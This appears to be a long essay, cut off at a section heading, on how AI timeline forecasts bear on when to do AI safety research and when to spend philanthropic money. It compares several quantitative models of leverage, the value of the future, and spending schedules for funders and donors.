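Suppose the researcher gives a 20% chance to AI before 2030 and a 50% chance to AI in the 2030s. If a year of work aimed at the earlier scenario would reduce the risk three times as much as a year aimed at the later one, the earlier scenario is the better target, although it is much less likely, because 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 is more than 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Forecasters publish new probabilities every few months, but far fewer people have tried to estimate how much a year of work would reduce the risk in each scenario, and they have relied mostly on guesses.

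### Two models that disagree

Cotton-Barratt made one of the first attempts in 2015, comparing work aimed at "soon" and "later" scenarios. Soon meant roughly human-level AI within 20 years, by 2035, and later meant the 50 years after that. The simpler of the two models considers only the direct value of the work, and multiplies three ratios:

- how likely early AI is, compared with late AI;
- how relevant today's work would be to early AI, compared with late AI;
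- how much total effort late AI would receive, compared with early AI.

Total effort matters because, with logarithmic returns, one more research-year is worth 1/R. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses for each ratio, and the medians give

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

Extra work aimed at early AI is then about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at late AI, even though these researchers thought late AI was four or five times as likely.

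This model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt's growth model makes nearly the opposite assumption, which is that work attracts more work and total effort grows exponentially. If someone adds 1% to all the work done so far, the total will still be 1% higher in 2030 or 2060. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success at either date, so the amount of future effort no longer matters. What matters is how large a percentage one research-year adds to past work, and it adds a larger percentage where people have done less. The median guess was that late AI had already received three times as much work as early AI, which gives

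0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

Work aimed at late AI is now half again as valuable as work aimed at early AI.

Cotton-Barratt deliberately made the models err in different directions and expects the truth to lie between them. The direct model leaves out the training and recruitment through which early work leads to more work later. The growth model assumes that this growth never levels off, and that work aimed at AI arriving early attracts no work aimed at AI arriving late.

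The guesses are a bigger problem. Eight people estimated the probability ratio after discussing it, and five people estimated each of the others without discussion.

| Ratio | Lowest guess | Median | Highest guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance, early to late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total effort, late to early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Past work, late to early | 1 | 3 | 10 |

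The direct model gives 0.12 with all the lowest guesses and 153 with all the highest. The growth model ranges from 0.17 to 17. Probably nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt notes that moving from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. Judging by these models, neither kind of work is thousands of times better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity to help with one scenario will often beat an ordinary one to help with the other.

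The probability guess is also out of date. Interpolating Ord's 2026 forecast gives about a 42% chance of transformative AI by the end of 2035 and a 37% chance in the following 50 years. This raises the first ratio from 0.22 to about 1.1. With the other medians unchanged, the direct model gives about 17 and the growth model about 3.4, so both results favour working towards AI arriving before 2036.

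But the other medians have probably changed as well. Most safety researchers now study language models, and much of that work is more relevant to early AI. If two-thirds of all past work has gone into early AI, the last ratio in the table falls from 3 to 0.5, and the growth model's result falls to about 0.6. That would favour late AI again, because early AI would no longer be the neglected scenario.

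### When people make the important decisions

A split at 2035 is also too coarse for someone choosing between a project that would produce results in 2028 and one that would do so in 2033. Levin (2026) proposes four shorter periods in *Timelines to what?*, published in *Multiplier*, a newsletter from the funder Coefficient Giving.

Levin objects to treating AI's arrival as a deadline. Many of the decisions that shape the outcome will fall in the years before and after any particular milestone, and people have probably made some already. After AI passes the point where it could take over, people may still have to decide how to use it. Levin therefore replaces the distribution of arrival dates with a distribution of decision importance, meaning the share of important decisions that falls in each period, weighted by how much each one matters.

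The two distributions can differ a lot. Greenblatt gives a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031, but in conversation with Levin he placed only about 40% of decision importance before 2033. Levin takes Greenblatt's figures and multiplies them by a guess at leverage in each period:

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
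| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13 | 13% |

The last column shows what Levin calls the DIAL distribution ("decision importance, adjusted for leverage"). With that adjustment, the period with the least decision importance becomes the best one to aim at.

Levin applies this to someone considering a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective from then until the end of 2036, and would make no difference after that. If they assume that AI arrives at the end of 2033 and that nothing counts afterwards, the two options are exactly equal, because seven years of work without the degree achieve as much as five years at 1.4 times the effect. If they use a distribution of arrival dates instead, getting the degree is slightly better.

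With decision importance, starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so it is still the better choice. With the leverage-adjusted shares, starting immediately scores 87 and the degree scores 61. The student would miss the two years in which their work matters most, and a 40% improvement afterwards wouldn't make up for that.

The multipliers of 3 and 1/3 have a weak basis. Levin crudely adapted them from the median answers to a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, which asked a slightly different question. Levin says the multipliers are quite possibly "totally wrong", but finds the arguments for a steeper set about as good as those for a flatter one.

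Someone who accepts Greenblatt's 15% can reach Levin's conclusion about the degree with a multiplier well below 3. The two options tie when the multiplier for the years before 2029 is 1.2, and starting work is better at anything higher. At Levin's value of 3, the degree would have to double the student's yearly effect to break even.

The example also assumes that work affects only the decisions people make in the same period. That is reasonable for a government adviser and wrong for most research, because a result from 2027 can still inform a decision in 2035. For a researcher, the value of work at a given date depends on all the decisions still to come. If people use results at once and the results never become obsolete, Levin's figures give these date weights:

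| Research done at the start of | Decision importance alone | With leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 1 |
| 2029 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 2033 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 2037 | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Decision importance alone implies a discount rate of 8–9% a year. Including leverage raises the rate to 25% a year up to 2029, and to an average of 17% a year up to 2033. A funder who accepts Levin's multipliers would therefore use a rate close to the Center for AI Safety's default of 20%, even with only 15% of decision importance falling before 2029.

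A funder who divides by total effort and also applies a high early multiplier risks double counting. Much of the case for that multiplier is that few people will have worked on the problem if AI arrives soon, and dividing by total effort already accounts for that. In the earlier example with three deadlines, total effort was 10,000, 25,000 and 100,000 research-years. Dividing by those totals gives multipliers of 2.5, 1 and 1/4 relative to the middle deadline, which are close to Levin's. A funder who has already done this should add only the part of leverage that comes from something else, such as knowing which companies are likely to build the AI.

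Levin's method also mixes two kinds of date, because the decision importance figures refer to when people make decisions and the multipliers refer to when AI arrives. Suppose a legislature passes an important AI law in 2028 and AI arrives in 2040. The work behind the law falls in the first period, but a multiplier of 3 is too generous because thousands of people will have a chance to improve the law before it matters most.

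### What a good outcome is worth

Both proposals mainly compare how much a given amount of work reduces the danger. They don't cover whether the future that people save would be equally good in each case. Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill added this consideration in a January 2026 analysis for Forethought.

The newsletter edition, *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives their formula. Let P be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover, and K the value of the future if people avoid one, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). If somebody's work changes P from P₀ to P₁ and K from K₀ to K₁, the gain is

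(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀).

The first term is the value of making a takeover less likely. The second is the value of improving the future if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power. Since K₀ multiplies the reduction in risk, preventing a takeover is worth more in scenarios where the future would go well without one.

Taylor and MacAskill separately estimated K₀ for three dates by which AI research might be fully automated:

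| Full automation by the end of | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Each figure is the product of four probabilities: that the world avoids a situation in which fewer than 20 people control nearly everything, that it avoids other catastrophes, such as a great-power war, that enough people with good enough values hold power, and that these people then avoid serious mistakes in working out what they value and in bargaining with everyone else.

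MacAskill's figures are a fifth to a third of Taylor's, mostly because he gives only a 14–20% chance that people with good enough values will hold power, while Taylor gives 55–65%. This disagreement hardly matters for choosing a date, since the choice depends only on the ratios between dates. Taylor considers the future about 29% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill considers it 54% more valuable.

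Both estimates peak in 2035 because the danger of a coup in the United States falls with later arrival dates, while the danger from a Chinese lead grows. If AI research is automated in 2027, progress will probably be very fast, and a small group in the United States could seize control before institutions react. By 2045 institutions should be better prepared, but China is more likely to lead. For 2027, Taylor roughly estimates an 85% chance that the United States gains a decisive lead and a 22% risk of a coup if it does. Multiplied together, these add 19 percentage points to the risk of extreme concentration of power. By 2045 this contribution falls to about 2 points. China's contribution rises from 5 points to 25, because Taylor raises its chance of a decisive lead from 10% to 50% and assumes a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it gets one. The low value for 2045 therefore depends heavily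 on a guess about Chinese politics two decades from now.

By these figures, work aimed at early AI has to reduce risk by more than work aimed at later AI to justify the same effort. Suppose a researcher's work would lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if automation arrives in 2035. To be worth as much if automation arrives in 2027, the same effort would have to lower the risk by at least 1.29 points (Taylor) or 1.54 points (MacAskill). This comparison doesn't account for how likely each date is.

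Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would meet this standard, so it suggests they focus on the shorter timelines. It advises funders to aim closer to 2035. If AI arrives very soon, the field will probably be short of people rather than money, and nobody can sensibly spend tens of billions of dollars before 2028 on projects that don't exist yet. With more time, funders can increase their spending gradually. A later transition is also likely to be slower, which might give them a longer period in which to pay for controllable AI systems that can do a human researcher's job.

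For people who want to improve the future given that nobody loses control of AI, Forethought tentatively recommends working towards a 2045 arrival. Their work matters only if there is no takeover, and Forethought expects that avoiding one is more likely on longer timelines. If the chance were 60% with early AI and 80% with late AI (invented figures), the same improvement would be worth a third more with late AI. It is less clear whether people could improve the future more with early or late AI. By 2045 they should understand the problems better and have more money, but the safety community may have lost its close ties with the leading companies.

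If the multiplier of 3 in Levin's answer describes only how much more risk a person can remove when AI comes early, it should fall by the difference in K₀, to about 2.3 on Taylor's figures or 1.9 on MacAskill's. The dates don't match exactly, but both results are well above the 1.2 at which the master's degree ties. The value of the future affects the answer much less than Cotton-Barratt's ratio for total effort, for which the guesses ranged from 1.4 to 30.

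Taylor and MacAskill place little confidence in their numbers. They describe many of them as guesses they can't explain, and had expected longer timelines to lead to better futures until they considered how much more influence China might have. They write that "creating these estimates on a different day" could have put 2027 first. The arithmetic also seems to contain a small mistake. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, and correcting this would reduce the lead of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%, without changing the order of the three dates. Taylor and MacAskill consider the general point more important than the figures, and it does seem more likely to hold up.

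### The case for aiming early

Greenblatt agrees with Ord that people should have broad timelines, but thinks most should still focus on AI arriving early, partly because that case is more neglected and partly because people can aim more accurately at a near date. They know roughly which companies, training methods and politicians will be involved in 2028, but can only speculate about 2040.

A further argument is that an early arrival is riskier, and that most work achieves more where the risk is higher. This is true only up to a point. Suppose some piece of work improves the odds of avoiding a catastrophe by 10%:

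| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | After the work | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.8% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 10.9% | 0.9 |

The gain from safety research is largest when success and failure are equally likely, so if the risk is 10% with late AI and 50% with early AI, early AI is a much better target. If the risk is 50% with late AI and 90% with early AI, late AI is the better target. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists both possibilities. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely will probably find most of the danger in unusually short timelines, and should work on those. Someone who thinks it very likely may see a real chance of success only if AI takes longer, and should prepare to use the extra time.

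It isn't certain that early AI is riskier, either. Forethought thinks it probably is, but gives one important reason for doubt. Current models may be unusually easy to align because they learn from human writing and pick up a detailed understanding of human values. AI that arrives soon is especially likely to be built this way.

Greenblatt also expects work for short timelines to remain useful if AI arrives late, and work for long timelines to help less if it arrives early. Aiming for early AI can therefore be better even when well-aimed work is worth more for late AI. Suppose that a year of well-aimed work is worth 2 units for early AI and 3 for late AI, after accounting for how likely each is. If work aimed at early AI also achieves 70% of what is possible for late AI, its total value is 2 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.1. If work aimed at late AI achieves only 30% of what is possible for early AI, its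 total is 3 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6. If both kinds of work carried over by 50%, aiming for late AI would be better, by 4 to 3.5.

Some evidence supports Greenblatt on this. Human feedback remained useful after the networks first trained with it went out of date, while MIRI's search for a replacement for gradient descent produced little that anyone could apply to the systems that arrived. Forethought adds that researchers who work on short timelines form a community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer. Levin thinks a degree is fairly safe compared with research aimed at a distant date, because the degree will still be useful if the early years pass without AI, while the research depends on guesses about how people will build AI much later.

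Still, work for short timelines can do harm if AI arrives late. Ord told Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that he worries about people giving up their principles to please the politicians or companies now in charge. That is a bad trade if other people are in charge when AI arrives. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that too much confident talk about early AI could look silly if AI didn't arrive on schedule, making it harder to get attention for AI that arrives later.

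### The case for a portfolio

Ord accepts that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and more neglected, and that it prepares for the period when society is least ready. He thinks governments should do much more of it. But he rejects the blanket advice to work only on projects that produce benefits within a year or two.

Ord's main argument, as with the five-year book project, is that the likely loss is small compared with what a long project can achieve. In the interview with Wiblin, he estimates that the risk of finishing too late reduces the value of a five-year project by 20%, or perhaps 50%. A project that would otherwise achieve 10 or 100 times as much as the alternative is still far better after that reduction. His example is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000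 people have joined, and Ord thinks this has achieved thousands of times as much as his own donations would have.

Leverage makes the loss larger than suggested by Ord's figures, which count only the chance of being too late. Suppose a project starts at the beginning of 2027 and has no effect until 2032. On Greenblatt's decision importance figures, about 66% of the important decisions would still be ahead. With Levin's multipliers, the project would keep only 38% of its value, so it would have to be 2.6 times as good (1/0.38) as a project that takes effect immediately.

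This threshold explains much of the apparent disagreement between Ord and Greenblatt. A master's degree that makes someone 1.4 times as effective falls well short of it, as would most ordinary career investments. A rare chance to found a successful institution would easily meet it. Greenblatt is advising most people, while Ord is mainly defending the exceptions.

Organisations and movements reach multipliers of 10 or 100 through years of growth, though, and Giving What We Can has been growing for 17 years. Someone who uses a multiplier based on 30 years of growth and subtracts 20% for the chance of early AI overvalues the project, because if AI arrives in year ten, most of that growth won't have happened.

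Ord also thinks fear of regret distorts these choices. People imagine spending four years building an institution that AI then makes irrelevant, and they don't want to be a "chump". But a decision can be right on the evidence and still turn out badly. The common mistake may have changed since 2015, when Cotton-Barratt worried about the opposite regret. He thought people might avoid work on early AI because, in most of the cases where AI didn't come soon, they would seem to have wasted 20 years.

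Some of the projects Ord wants are useful only if AI arrives late. A European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AI arrived in two years, but might be the most important project if it took ten. By the mid-2030s, mass unemployment could make slowing AI down popular with voters, and governments might have taken over from today's leading companies. A field that planned only for 2028 would have no treaties or institutions ready for those conditions.

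Diminishing returns give a separate reason for a portfolio. Suppose the chance of early AI is 20% and the chance of late AI 80%. The field has 1,000 research-years to spend now, and later researchers will add another 3,000 if AI is late. With logarithmic returns, and no overlap between the two kinds of work, the best plan makes the last research-year equally valuable in each scenario. If x research-years go to early AI,

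0.2/x = 0.8/(4,000 − x),

which gives x = 800. So 80% of today's work should prepare for a scenario with a 20% chance, because nobody else will be able to prepare for it later. But if the whole field followed that reasoning and put all 1,000 research-years into early AI, the next research-year would be worth a third more if it went to late AI. Leverage depends on what everyone else is doing, and advice to aim early becomes worse as more people take it.

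### Who should aim at which date

Delaney thinks the arguments for shorter timelines are slightly stronger overall, and suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's forecast instead of the median. One reason is that people who plan for an early arrival can change course if AI comes late, while those who plan for a late arrival may have no time left to do so if it comes early. Delaney makes an exception for work such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end.

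The rule is easy to apply, but people with different forecasts would still make very different plans. Ord's 30th percentile is around spring 2033 and Greenblatt's is early 2029, based on interpolation between their published figures. Delaney calls the rule very simplistic because, in theory, one should weigh an action's effects across every possible arrival date.

People with the same forecast should often work towards different dates. Delaney recommends that staff at leading AI companies and people in key government jobs focus on very short timelines, and that high-school students focus on longer ones. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a similar argument in a May 2026 interview with Qureshi, comparing a senior government official with a new graduate. The official can influence a decision next month, while the graduate may have little influence for years and so loses less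 by preparing for a later date.

Ord draws the same conclusion for the field as a whole. Somebody should be preparing for each plausible arrival date, but no one person has to prepare for them all. People who can achieve something now should keep working on it, and a person with a rare opportunity to build an institution over a decade shouldn't drop it because AI might come first. Ord compares the problem to planning for a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten. A town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and should also start building earthworks, which would divert the lava if they were finished in time.

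None of this settles how many people should be working on each date. Ord suspects that the safety community may already be betting too heavily on early AI, while Levin isn't sure that its current efforts are far from the leverage-adjusted shares, which put 44% before 2029. Neither counts how much work now goes towards each date. Delaney suggests that someone should, and a reader also proposed a table rating the leverage of each kind of project in each period. Without that count, a researcher choosing a topic can't tell how neglected the early scenarios still are.

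## Buying research now or saving to buy it later

A funder who doesn't pay for a year of safety research in 2027 still has the money in 2032, usually with interest, whereas a researcher who spends 2027 on something else can't use that year for safety work later. The funder may therefore be right to wait when the researcher isn't, even if they agree about timelines and the value of the research.

People can store labour only indirectly. They can take a well-paid job, save the salary and hire researchers later, but *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (Dickens, 2021) points out that this is very wasteful if there aren't enough talented people to hire. Recruiting and training others is more like an investment. Dickens modelled this with invented inputs, assuming that recruitment returns 20% a year, the field has 1% of the labour it needs, and the median date for AGI is 2050. The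 best strategy in the model was then to do nothing except build up the field until 2050. Dickens wasn't sure the model handled labour correctly, and few forecasters now think the field has that long.

### When waiting pays

Suppose that a dollar invested today grows to G(t) dollars in t years, and that the price of a research-year changes from P(0) to P(t). Waiting is better only if

G(t) × P(0)/P(t) × w(t) > 1.

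The first two factors give the number of research-years the funder could buy later for each one they could buy now. The date weight w(t) then converts that number into the equivalent number of research-years done today.

With a 15% return, a constant price and the Center for AI Safety's 20% discount, each year of waiting multiplies the value of the money by 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92, so the funder should spend now. After five years the product is 0.66. If the price of equivalent research halves in that time, the product doubles to about 1.3, and the funder should wait. The next table gives the product after five years for other returns, with the same discount:

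| Yearly return | Price rises by half | Price stays the same | Price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| 15% | 0.44 | 0.66 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The price of research and its date weight aren't independent. Research gets much cheaper when AI agents can do it. Anthropic's agents cost $4 an hour in August, when a human researcher cost $150, a gap much larger than a halving. But everyone else can then buy that research cheaply too, so one more research-year achieves less. In the earlier example with three deadlines, work that agents can do had a weight of only 0.08 in 2030. One dollar grows to $1.52 in three years at 15%, so the price of that work would have to fall more than eightfold for waiting to be worthwhile. Work that agents can't do had a weight of 0.35, but there is no reason for its price to fall. It may well rise, since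 experienced researchers are scarce and a lot of new money is about to compete for them.

G(t) also has to include the chance that the money disappears, or that its owner comes to prefer another cause.

### How fast earlier models spent the money

Dickens's 2021 model was an early attempt to calculate a whole spending schedule. In the model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety and decides once a decade how much of it to spend, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research will make it safe. Everyone dies if the funder hasn't bought enough research by the time AGI arrives. If it has, humanity survives and the remaining money goes to other good things.

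With a median date of 2050, spending in the model is about 3% of the money a year in the decades around the median. If the median is ten years away, spending rises to 5% a year for the first decade. If it is 100 years away, spending is zero for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

These rates are low partly because the model assigns value to leftover money. A reader objected that if AGI goes well, the future will be astronomically valuable however much is left in the fund, so the funder should maximise only the chance of success. An earlier draft had used that goal, which led the funder to spend a much larger share each decade, and in some cases everything at once. Dickens changed the goal to check whether shorter timelines would still lead to faster spending when the money had another use, and they did. The direction of the effect is therefore more reliable than the specific rates of 3% and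 5%.

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model, also with a single funder. The money buys research and influence over AI developers. Each kind of spending has diminishing returns, and what it buys loses value over time. By Cook's guesses, research loses about 3% a year and influence loses half its value in under three years. Influence also gets more expensive as more people compete for it. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps most in the middle. The funder maximises

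∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at t, Q(t) is the chance of success if it does, and d is a discount rate of 2% for other disasters.

The best average spending rate for 2022–2030 depended on timelines and on how hard the problem was, as measured by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022:

| Chance of success in 2022 | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
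|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | about 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| 10% (medium) | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| 4% (hard) | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3%, and concluded that they should spend at least 5% and in some cases up to 35%.

Difficulty has opposite effects in the first and last columns because of the S-shaped curve. When the problem is hard, moderate spending barely changes the chance of success. A funder with decades left can save until they have enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder who expects AGI in eight years has to try to get there right away.

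Ord's median forecast from 2026 is 12 years away. That falls between Cook and Corlouer's 2030 and 2040 columns, which were 8 and 18 years away when they wrote. Kokotajlo's forecasts are shorter than the timelines in any column.

The best schedule usually did 5–15% better than spending only the investment returns. It did up to 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year when the median timeline was 2030, but less than 2% better when the median was 2050 and the problem was hard. These gains are relative, so a 39% improvement would raise a 10% chance of success to about 14%.

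The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". In a later version that allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of them, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The later version is the better guide for a funder who doesn't trust any single set of guesses, and its results make the case for 35% look fragile.

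Cook and Corlouer consider the model's biggest weakness to be that it leaves out research the funder doesn't pay for, and there could be a lot of it if timelines are long. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, that better AI doesn't speed up safety research, and that diminishing returns stay the same over time. But funders in 2022 lacked good projects and people to assess them, and early grants might have made later money easier to spend.

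The starting fund also illustrates the danger of saving. Cook assumed it was $4 billion, roughly 15% of the wealth connected with effective altruism. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the analysis came out. The model assumed an initial return of 20% a year, and its original version included no chance of a loss.

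### How much is a better forecast worth?

A funder could also spend time improving the forecast before choosing a schedule. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to compare a short forecast (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). If a funder who was nearly certain of the medium forecast became nearly certain of the short one and changed plans, the chance of success would rise by about 40%. The opposite change would raise it by about 20%.

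If a funder's credence in the short forecast changed by less than 10 percentage points, the new spending schedule was hardly better than the old one, and even a move from 40% to 60% gained very little. A funder who already takes both forecasts seriously therefore doesn't need to change the budget every time the AI Futures Project revises its medians. Cook added that funders in 2022 were spending more slowly than even the medium forecast justified, so they should have spent more whichever forecast was right.

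A much simpler model gives similar advice to individual donors. In Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, the donor wants to give the same amount every year until a "singularity", after which money no longer matters. Early gifts have longer to compound and later ones benefit from better information, so Dickens spreads them evenly. If the singularity is certain to come in five years, the donor gives 20% a year, and if it is certain to come in ten, 10%. With even odds, the donor gives half of each, which is 15% a year for five years and then 5%. In general, the share of the original fund to give in year T is

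sum of p(t)/t over all t from T onwards.

With a median of seven years, this comes to about 20% in the first year.

Dickens left out investment returns, reasoning that a normal 5% a year would change little. A reader thought a fund that invests in AI could reasonably expect 50–100% a year. The reader argued that AI, robotics and semiconductors might be 3% of the world's capital today and could become most of it after an intelligence explosion, which would multiply an investment about 30 times in a decade. Dickens replied that stocks which do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, so past returns of 50–100% can't justify expecting similar returns in the future.

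The disagreement matters because, with a 20% annual discount and a constant price for research, waiting is better than buying now if investments return more than 25% a year. Thirty-fold growth in a decade is about 40% a year, which is above that threshold, while Dickens's 5% is far below it.

### The case for saving

MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson suggest even higher returns in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast conversation about early-stage research. They say a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously could plausibly expect 10 to 100 times their money back, because the market hasn't priced it in. They argue that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion instead of before it.

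Their argument depends on returns and also on what donors could do with the money later. Organisations today grow slowly because they have to find and train good people. Once AI systems can fully replace human workers, a donor could expand a project without hiring anyone, and could direct large numbers of AI researchers to neglected work such as interpretability, information security and defences against pandemics. Donors who adapt faster than governments and large institutions might also find "crazy philanthropic bargains". On this view, much of the best giving happens after AGI arrives, so its arrival isn't a deadline for giving.

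MacAskill and Davidson themselves raise several objections to waiting. New money could crowd out what the donor saved, and heavy spending could attract grifters. Donors' values could change over a long wait, though irrevocably handing the money to an independent foundation could guard against this. The case for waiting is also much weaker for small donors. MacAskill himself worries that giving money away well may require learning from one real project after another, which no amount of AI thinking can speed up. That would be a form of the serial depth that Ord described in 2014.

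*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026), written for the grant platform Manifund, reports that an unpublished draft by MacAskill suggested a large donor might give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N and colleagues would give 30–50%. Spread over the roughly three and a half years from August 2026, MacAskill's figure is about 1.5% of the original budget a year, and theirs is roughly 9–15%. MacAskill's rate is slower than the spending that Cook and Corlouer criticised in 2022.

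Part of this gap comes from a disagreement about what the money is for. Carol N explains that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives could differ enormously in value, so choosing among them may matter more than survival. A donor who agrees can expect many good opportunities during and after the intelligence explosion. MacAskill's argument is weaker for research on preventing an AI takeover, because that research has to come earlier. A reader of Carol N's essay quotes an objection from Zvi Mowshowitz, who believes that a donor who waits will find that either humanity has already lost or it is winning and funding is abundant.

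### Other people's fortunes

The critics' main objection is that the donors most likely to care about AI already own AI stocks. Suppose a donor's $1 billion would be half of all philanthropic funding this year. Carol N argues that if the donor waits for it to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that other AI investors have yet to give will also have grown tenfold, so the donor's $10 billion will be 1% of $1 trillion.

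Some of that wealth arrived last month, when Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the seven founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. The figure of $100 billion a year may be too high, though. Pollard cites a widely read estimate from May that the valuations of leading US AI companies could add $37 billion or more a year to philanthropy.

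If the deadline is known to be far off, a donor's share of this year's funding is also the wrong measure of impact. Dollars spent now and later add to the same total, as research-years do, and the saved dollars have had time to grow. Early money has an advantage only if the deadline might come before the new fortunes do, or if spending now makes later money more effective.

The chance of an early deadline doesn't have to be large. Suppose that total spending on safety is $2 billion if the deadline comes before the new money, and L billion if it comes afterwards. With logarithmic returns, a dollar is worth one divided by the total. If p is the chance of the early deadline, a dollar spent now is worth

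p/2 + (1 − p)/L,

and a dollar that grows tenfold is worth 10(1 − p)/L, since it comes too late for the early deadline. Spending now is better if p is above the following thresholds:

| Total spending if the deadline is late | Chance of an early deadline needed |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 47% |
| $100 billion | 15% |
| $1 trillion | 2% |

Cheaper AI labour hardly changes the bottom row. If research becomes ten times cheaper, a donor's savings buy ten times as much, but so do everyone else's, and the threshold stays at about 2%. MacAskill and Davidson's argument about AI labour is therefore strongest for a donor whom few others imitate.

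The table also shows how much the critics' argument depends on what the new donors fund. If they spend a trillion dollars on AI safety, almost any realistic forecast favours spending now. If most of the money goes to global health and animal welfare, or is never given away, a donor needs to expect very short timelines to reach the same conclusion. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the pledge is voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing. The figure in that title, from October, was about $30 billion below November's, so the size of the pledge also depends heavily on the share price.

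One analysis from before the flotation argues for spending sooner, and its argument doesn't depend on the exact rate of return. It estimates that almost $100 billion is available for AI safety philanthropy, mostly from Anthropic shares, while safety non-profits use about $1 billion a year. (Someone else put the total at $40 billion.) The best opportunities already have funding, so the next grant is several times worse than the average one, and doubling the rate of giving would roughly halve its value again. But if funders will later have far more money than they can use well, they lose little by giving up some of it. At a return of 100% a year, eight years of spending $1 billion a year would cost only about $2 billion today, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … comes to just under 2. Even if returns are much lower, $8 billion is a small part of $100 billion.

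This reasoning applies to funders who will receive some of the new money or who share the goals of those who will. For them, early and late grants come from one large budget, most of which has yet to arrive. The reasoning would fail if funders could spend tens of billions of dollars on useful research during crunch time. According to the analysis, buying AI labour is the most promising way to do this, but it is very uncertain whether anyone could spend even $10 billion on it effectively.

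### Who could buy AI labour in crunch time?

Saving for crunch time makes sense only if there is a period when AI systems can replace researchers, their developers will sell access to outsiders, and people can still act on the results. MacAskill and Davidson assume that donors will be able to direct such systems. But companies may stop selling outsiders their best models, as the earlier debate about unfinished research showed.

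Waiting can be better than spending now even if donors aren't certain they'll have access to the best AI labour. Suppose the return is still 15% and the discount 20%, and the price of research halves in five years if donors can buy that labour but stays the same if they have to hire people. Waiting is then worth 1.32 times as much as spending now with access and 0.66 times as much without it, so it is better if the chance of access is above 52%.

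Carol N also thinks that waiting until AI can do everything, then giving it hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, amounts to letting AI take over. She would spend the money while people still have power, and use AI for the many tasks it can already do. Her objection is strongest for alignment research, because donors would be relying on systems they can't yet trust for the research meant to make those systems trustworthy. It matters less for work whose results people can check, such as finding bugs in software.

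Cook and Corlouer modeled a version of crunch time they called a fire alarm, when funders learn that AGI is about six months away and spend some of their remaining money. They assumed that doubling spending in that period would produce only about 3.5% more research, because only a few people inside the leading company would have the necessary information and tools. Even so, being able to spend a tenth of the fund in those six months raised the value of the whole plan by 36%. Because returns diminish so steeply, a small reserve is almost as useful as a large one, so funders can keep some money back and spend the rest early.

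MacAskill and Davidson assume almost the opposite about returns, that AI labour lets donors turn very large sums into useful work. Cook and Corlouer had suggested that anyone who expected highly capable AI assistants should assume higher returns to research after the fire alarm. But their default results assume no fire alarm, so the 5–35% range can't settle the 2026 debate.

### Buying AI labour before crunch time

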